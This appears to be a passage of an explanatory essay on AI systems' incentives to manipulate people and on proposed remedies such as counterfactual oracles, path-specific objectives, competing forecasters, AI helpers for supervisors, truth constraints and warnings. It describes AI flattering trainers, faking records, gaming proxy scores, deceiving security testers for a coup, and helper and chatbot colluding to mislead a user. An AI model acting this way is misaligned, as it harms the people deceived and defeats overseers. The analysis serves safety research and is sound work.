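A system whose goal is a human reaction still needs people, however capable it becomes. Greater ability mainly gives approval-trained systems more ways to get that reaction. Cotra suggests that if Alex wanted a certain group to believe it was doing a good job, it could invent all the records they saw, leaving them in something like *The Truman Show*, the film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. It could also change the people themselves, using indoctrination, drugs or brain surgery. These possibilities are extreme, but Alex could pursue them for the same goal that made it flatter its trainers.

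A very capable system might not need to manipulate people. If it could cure diseases and make most goods cheap, it could satisfy people by giving them what they already wanted.

But some wants conflict in ways that greater wealth doesn't resolve. Suppose two sisters both want to live in their late parents' house, and neither can bear the other having it. A system scored on their combined satisfaction can raise its score by making one of them stop wanting the house. It might tell her about the damp in the walls, which would be rational persuasion if the damp were real and serious. Or it might spend months souring her memories of growing up there. A score that depends only on how satisfied the sisters end up gives the system no reason to prefer the honest method.

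The incentive to manipulate people could also disappear in a way that is bad for them, if the system's goal is only a proxy for human satisfaction. Clark gives the example of a system that counts smiles. It could reach its goal even if no people were left. If faking the count is easier than making people smile, the system no longer has an incentive to manipulate people or to make them happy.

### If human influence fades gradually

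People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI does this work instead, economies and states will no longer need people and will lose this reason to serve them.

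Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and can keep power by paying off the elite and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. This could happen without anyone planning it, as companies replace staff with AI because their competitors have done so, and ministries let AI draft laws because it is faster. People might become richer for a while and go on voting, but their votes would have less and less effect.

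Few AI systems would have much reason to manipulate an ordinary person if they could act without people. They would have equally little reason to serve her or give her honest arguments, because these also take effort and she would have little to offer in return. Similarly, a government that doesn't need her vote has little reason to lie to her or fix her road.

Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect much manipulation. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have reason to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. States could use AI to shape culture in ways that make it harder for people to organise. At the extreme, AI-made entertainment and propaganda might override people's judgment and direct their energy towards AI systems' goals.

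The two predictions are compatible if they apply at different times. As long as people's votes, money or labour matter, somebody gains by influencing how they use them. That incentive weakens when those resources lose their value, though manipulative content may keep spreading simply because it holds attention. But if AI systems still had a use for people's energy, people would still be relevant and could bargain by withholding it.

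Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them, such as forming movements, passing laws and resisting pressure. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden upheaval that fear of powerful AI could cause before the technology arrives. Burnham's proposal is a mild example of the reaction Jedlička expects.

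Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the decline and stop it. They answer that countries and companies that held back would lose out to those that didn't, and that economic power could be used to weaken political resistance. Neither side measures how strong the resistance would be. But if a strike or an election could reverse the decline, people's decisions would again be important enough to be worth influencing, so manipulation might increase just as people began to object.

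### If AI systems serve a small group

An AI system may also manipulate people on behalf of someone who wants power. Making AI systems more obedient wouldn't help, because the system would already be doing what its controller intended. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them.

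Until the replacement was complete, the leader would still need help from some people, and each of them would become more important. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and an AI system has an independent 50% chance of winning over each one. The chance of winning over all 20 is about one in a million. If AI systems can do the work of 15 of them, the chance of winning over the other five is about 3%. If only one official is still needed, the chance is 50%.

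The benefit of better manipulation also rises as the coup needs fewer officials. Raising the system's chance of manipulating each official from 50% to 60% barely changes the coup's chance of success when it needs 20 of them. The same improvement adds nearly 5 percentage points when the coup needs five officials and 10 points when it needs one. The incentive is therefore strongest when automation is nearly complete, and it disappears when the coup needs no officials at all.

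Some of the deception would have to happen earlier. Davidson and colleagues describe military robots that are secretly loyal to the head of an AI company. The robots would have to pass security tests before an army used them, so they would need to mislead the testers. The company head could also order existing AI systems to build the same loyalty into their successors without anyone else knowing.

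Persuasive AI could help such a group gain power in the first place. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI that is more persuasive than human experts may give more power to people who already have it, because they can most easily get and use the best systems. Even when both sides of a dispute have access, the companies that control the systems gain leverage over both. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the technology could also spread power more widely.

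If the group succeeded, strikes and civil disobedience would lose most of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The leader would have little reason to keep persuading the people who had supported the coup, since AI systems could replace them too.

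## Can the incentive be removed?

The incentive to manipulate a person disappears if her choice doesn't affect the system's goal, if she would choose what serves that goal anyway, if the system can't change her choice, or if something other than manipulation works better. Researchers, companies and governments have tried to create most of these conditions, but every method so far has drawbacks, often making the system less useful.

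### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The forecaster could raise its score by starting a bank run because its forecast influenced the events that determined its score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design, called a counterfactual oracle, that breaks this connection. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and a counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

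Each answer has a small chance, say one in 100, of staying hidden. If it stays hidden, an automated checker later scores the system by comparing the answer with what happened. Otherwise, the system gets a score of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing in a given week if depositors see no forecast. Announcing 95% would still start a run if depositors saw it, but the system would always score zero in that week. In a week when the forecast is hidden, it can't affect the bank, so the system does best by answering 10%. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this as cutting different arrows in the causal diagram in the two cases. There is never a complete path from the answer, through people's decisions, to the score, because nothing affects the score when people read the answer, and the answer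 has no effect on the world when they don't.

The drawback is that the answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publication then raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that stayed hidden. An ordinary forecaster could have scored perfectly by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would have raised the profit to 10.5.

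People need a warning to describe what would happen if it were not given. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions she can then prevent from coming true.

The design has other drawbacks. The system learns only from hidden answers, so if one in 100 stays hidden, 1,000 training examples take 100,000 questions. The checker must be able to score answers automatically and be safe from manipulation itself. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will, and it would then be predicting what happens after they read the second oracle's answer.

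*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the system plans with a world model where its answers stay hidden. People could still read every real answer, but an answer's quality would depend on how well the model represented a world without that answer.

### Ignoring one route to the goal

A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, but *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a similar idea to systems that act. It calls parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good score for. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its recommender should reward. The developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default behaviour.

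In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes him into a river and collects the 10 points. To prevent this, they treat the person's position as "delicate" and score the agent as if he were still on the path. Pushing him then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long route. If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it still responds to where he actually is.

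They also tested the method on simulated recommender systems whose users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed but didn't stop their drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, and accurate ones changed it faster because they kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless.

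Developers using the method must also estimate how people would have changed under the default behaviour. For effects over more than one step, experiments generally can't determine this without further assumptions, so developers have to rely on simulations or rough approximations.

A different drawback appears in the depot example. Suppose the company treats the planning officer's opinion as delicate and takes the honest case as the default. The agent's score then assumes a 40% chance of approval whatever it tells her. Making the honest case is worth 5.2, and so is sending her a blank page. Hinting about the newspapers is worth only 4.2 because it still risks exposure. The agent no longer has a reason to frighten her, but it also has no reason to show her the traffic survey, because both work by changing her opinion. The company would have to get the survey to her some other way.

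Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, note that penalizing a recommender for changing its users would give it a reason to stop them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective is better in this respect because it gives the recommender no reason to change users or to keep them the same. The working group adds that such an objective does not prevent echo chambers that form by accident.

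### Forecasters that compete

A company that asks a forecaster to compare two options wants to act on the answers, so hiding them is wasteful. Hudson instead uses two forecasters and gives each one its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the two results always add up to zero.

A single forecaster gained by giving the northern depot a 20% chance of opening on time instead of the true 50%, which led the company to build in the south. With two forecasters, getting the company to build in the south raises both accuracy scores equally, so neither gets ahead of the other.

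Lying can also lose points. Under Hudson's rule, the company goes by the more favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster gives the north 20% and its rival honestly gives it 50%, the company still builds in the north. The liar's expected accuracy score is −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so the liar is 0.22 behind. If both lied, either could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth. Overrating the south doesn't work either, because the company would then build there and discover the error.

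Hudson proves that with this arrangement the company always chooses its best option, provided the forecasters know the same things and each does the best it can given what the other reports. He also proves that no other kind of scoring that treats all options and outcomes alike achieves this. Honest forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by chance, so a developer has to build the competition in deliberately.

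He tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Ordinary training taught models to steer the simulated user towards actions whose results were easy to predict. These models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. Models trained to compete didn't learn to steer the user.

Hudson then retrained models that had already learned to steer the user's choice. Removing the reward for steering, by training the models as though their forecasts had no effect on that choice, reduced the steering. Making each model compete against a slightly different version of its own forecasts reduced it faster and further. Hudson guesses that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get the neglected option tried. This matters because manipulation can persist after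 it stops being useful, and here adding a new incentive worked better than only removing the old one.

The method requires a second forecast for every question and a careful description of the options. In Hudson's example, someone choosing between restaurants hasn't said what she would order, so a forecaster could still push her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy the meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this. Hudson shows that the user can search a long list quickly by repeatedly discarding half of it, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 options. Nobody has shown that the method works with real forecasts, or proved that it works when the forecasters know different things.

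Hidden answers, path-specific objectives and competition all change what a system is scored on. This removes the incentive for a system that pursues its score, but a forecaster that had come to care whether the bank survived would still have a reason to influence depositors. Cotra argues that a model might learn some goal other than its reward, and that possibility is as much a problem for these methods as for ordinary training.

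### AI helpers for human supervisors

Another approach keeps the score unchanged but gives the people who rate a system an AI helper. The helper might point out that a credible summary omits the main finding, or that a chatbot is flattering the user. Ward and colleagues call this scalable oversight because it is meant to let people supervise systems too capable for them to judge alone.

Adding a helper doesn't remove the incentive. The system's behaviour still affects what the person thinks, and her opinion still determines the rating. The system can now also influence the rating through the helper, which gives it a reason to deceive the helper as well.

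A good helper changes whether manipulation gets a better rating than honesty. Suppose the chatbot that claimed to have booked a flight gets a rating of 4 for honestly reporting the failure, 9 for a lie that the user believes, and 1 for a lie that the helper exposes. If the helper exposes half of all lies, lying gets an average rating of 5, so the chatbot does better to lie. If the helper exposes 80%, the average falls to 2.6. Honesty becomes the better choice once the helper exposes more than 62.5% of lies. A developer could truthfully report that its helpers had made lying score worse than honesty, even though the diagram looked as bad as before.

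That result holds only while the helper can catch the chatbot's deception. A more capable chatbot might forge the booking record that the helper checks, which would lower the rate of exposure again. Ward and colleagues leave open whether weaker systems can reliably help supervise stronger ones. They also worry that the two systems might collude, since the helper is useful only while it criticises the chatbot as strongly as it can. If both could get what they wanted by misleading the user together, they would both manipulate her, and she would trust each of them more.

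### Restricting what the system can tell people

A system has fewer ways to manipulate people if it can send them only a few possible messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of short answers that people already think are safe. An oracle that can answer only yes or no can do little to frighten anyone. It may still be able to make its answer come true by influencing the people who read it, so the design suits questions whose correct answers don't change when people read the oracle's answer.

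Short answers that are harmless on their own can also be harmful when combined. If people consider any 5-bit message safe, they might ask two oracles for 5 bits each, to get one of 1,024 possible answers instead of one of 32. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and score each answer before asking for the next, and to make sure that no oracle gains from what happens later.

Most people want more than 5 bits from a chatbot. A milder restriction is to make it tell the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. One experiment tested this restriction. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

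Without the restriction, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about equally good at raising and lowering belief in the theories, although about nine in ten of them were false. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. In the third experiment, with 818 participants, the researchers told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". It then raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

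The fall of roughly two-thirds had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations dropped by 14.4 points. In the rest, it tried to promote the theory and kept 64% of its earlier effect. The instruction thus protected people much better when it led the model to abandon the task than when the model still tried to mislead them.

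The remaining effect came mostly from true statements. Under the restriction, only 5.9% of the model's claims supporting the theories were clearly false, down from 22.8%. Checking each claim separately would therefore find few errors, even though the model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context.

The fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was told to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore build something like the accuracy rule into a model, though some evidently had not done so.

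Corrections helped too. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left participants believing the theory 5.8 points less than when they started. But a correction like this requires someone to know that the first conversation was misleading. All these models were also following a researcher's instruction to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether a model with its own reasons to mislead someone would obey a rule to be accurate.

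### Warning people as it happens

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested whether people resist manipulation better when it is pointed out to them. 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM activated after the model's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and labelled each manipulative message. Participants could open a message to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

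Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, towards the belief the model was promoting. Those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less, and thought the advice more biased and the model less ethical. If an effect this large held up in ordinary use, a system would have much less to gain by manipulating people.

The largest obstacle is that the interface took its labels from the model's own plan. Before each reply, the model had to write down which tactic and hidden aim it would use, and a real manipulator would have no reason to do that. When the researchers asked another language model to spot the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

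Every participant also talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show how many honest advisers people would start to distrust if a less reliable detector labeled them too. Trust in AI assistants generally fell in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Some loss of trust may therefore be part of how warnings protect people, but it would also make them harder to help.

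Participants mostly kept talking even when they could see the labels. They offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, and they disputed the content of the advice about six times as often as they challenged the model's motives. The researchers worry that warnings could create a "protective honeypot" by making people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave.

### Making manipulation expensive

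In the depot example, the agent lost 1 point for a 20% risk of exposure. Laws can raise the penalty, and better detection can raise the risk.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation where significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

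The ban covers distortion that is a system's "objective" or its "effect", so a company can't escape it by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. But the ban applies only if the harm is significant, which excludes many cases. Frightening Maria into paying another £10 a month for her budgeting assistant bypasses her reasoning, but few courts would call the loss significant. An assistant that did the same to a million users might earn an extra £10 million a month without seriously harming any of them.

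The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess, alongside cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The code's definition covers manipulating high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Manipulating decision-makers is close to the cases that matter most if AI systems need particular people's approval.

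OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to meet the code, covers all four risks. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but has no such tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that watching how people use a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

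That argument is reasonable for the influence operations and election interference OpenAI has in mind, because a campaign across many accounts leaves a pattern that no test of a single conversation would reveal. It is much weaker for a model that misleads the staff who decide whether to release it, because the manipulation has already worked by the time the model is released. OpenAI covers that possibility under loss of control, where the tiers include a model's ability to deceive and avoid detection.

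Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) makes a similar division. It keeps a danger level for manipulation that Google introduced in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google classes this as misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model. It separately addresses the risk that a model might undermine human control on its own initiative, by tracking the model's stealth and its awareness of its situation.

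Anthropic went less far in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised. It acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, on the grounds that nobody understood the ability well enough. OpenAI was also rewriting its main internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

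Separating misuse from loss of control makes sense for deciding who should run which tests. But a model's skill at persuasion and its incentive to use that skill matter most in combination, because a model that can sway a high-stakes decision poses a different risk if it also has something to gain from the result. A company that measures the two in separate programmes could find each one tolerable and overlook the combined risk.

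Another weakness of penalties is that they fall on companies, so a fine changes the depot agent's behaviour only if the company trains the agent to avoid whatever would lead to one. That training could fail in the usual way, by punishing only the manipulation that somebody notices. If the penalty for exposure doubled while the agent learned to cut its risk of exposure from 20% to 10%, the expected loss would still be 1.

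### Taking people out of the decision

The surest way to stop an AI system from manipulating a decision-maker is to remove the decision. If the town council approved every depot automatically, the agent would have no reason to frighten the planning officer, but nobody could refuse a depot on a flood plain. The same would be true if she stayed in her post but was expected to approve everything.

Whether the officer is worth keeping depends on how well she resists manipulation. Suppose half the proposed sites are good and would each benefit the town by 10, while the other half would flood and each harm it by 20. If the town approves everything, it loses an average of 5 per application. If the officer approves all the good sites and stops 90% of the bad ones, the town gains an average of 4. If manipulation reduces that 90% to 30%, the town loses 2, which is better than automatic approval but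 worse than not using the agent at all, where it loses nothing. Using the agent makes sense only if she stops at least half the bad sites.

An AI system's ability to manipulate people is a reason to give them help, or not to use the system on decisions where they can't resist it, but it is a poor reason to replace them with an automatic rule. Replacing them also tends to move the problem, because somebody still decides what the rule allows, and that person becomes worth manipulating instead.

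Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle presents the same choice on a small scale. An oracle that always shut down before anyone read its answers, and never got a score, would have no incentive to manipulate people or to be useful. Their solution lets people read nearly all the answers but bases the score on the few they don't read. People can still act on what they read, but the oracle gains nothing from how they act.

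A council could similarly have the officer decide most applications and send a random few to independent surveyors who never saw the agent's messages. If the agent's score depended only on the surveyors' ratings of its sites, it would gain nothing by frightening the officer, and she could still say no. But the council would have to pay the surveyors, and the agent would have little reason to explain its proposals to her. The arrangement would fail if the agent's goal were the depot itself rather than a high score.
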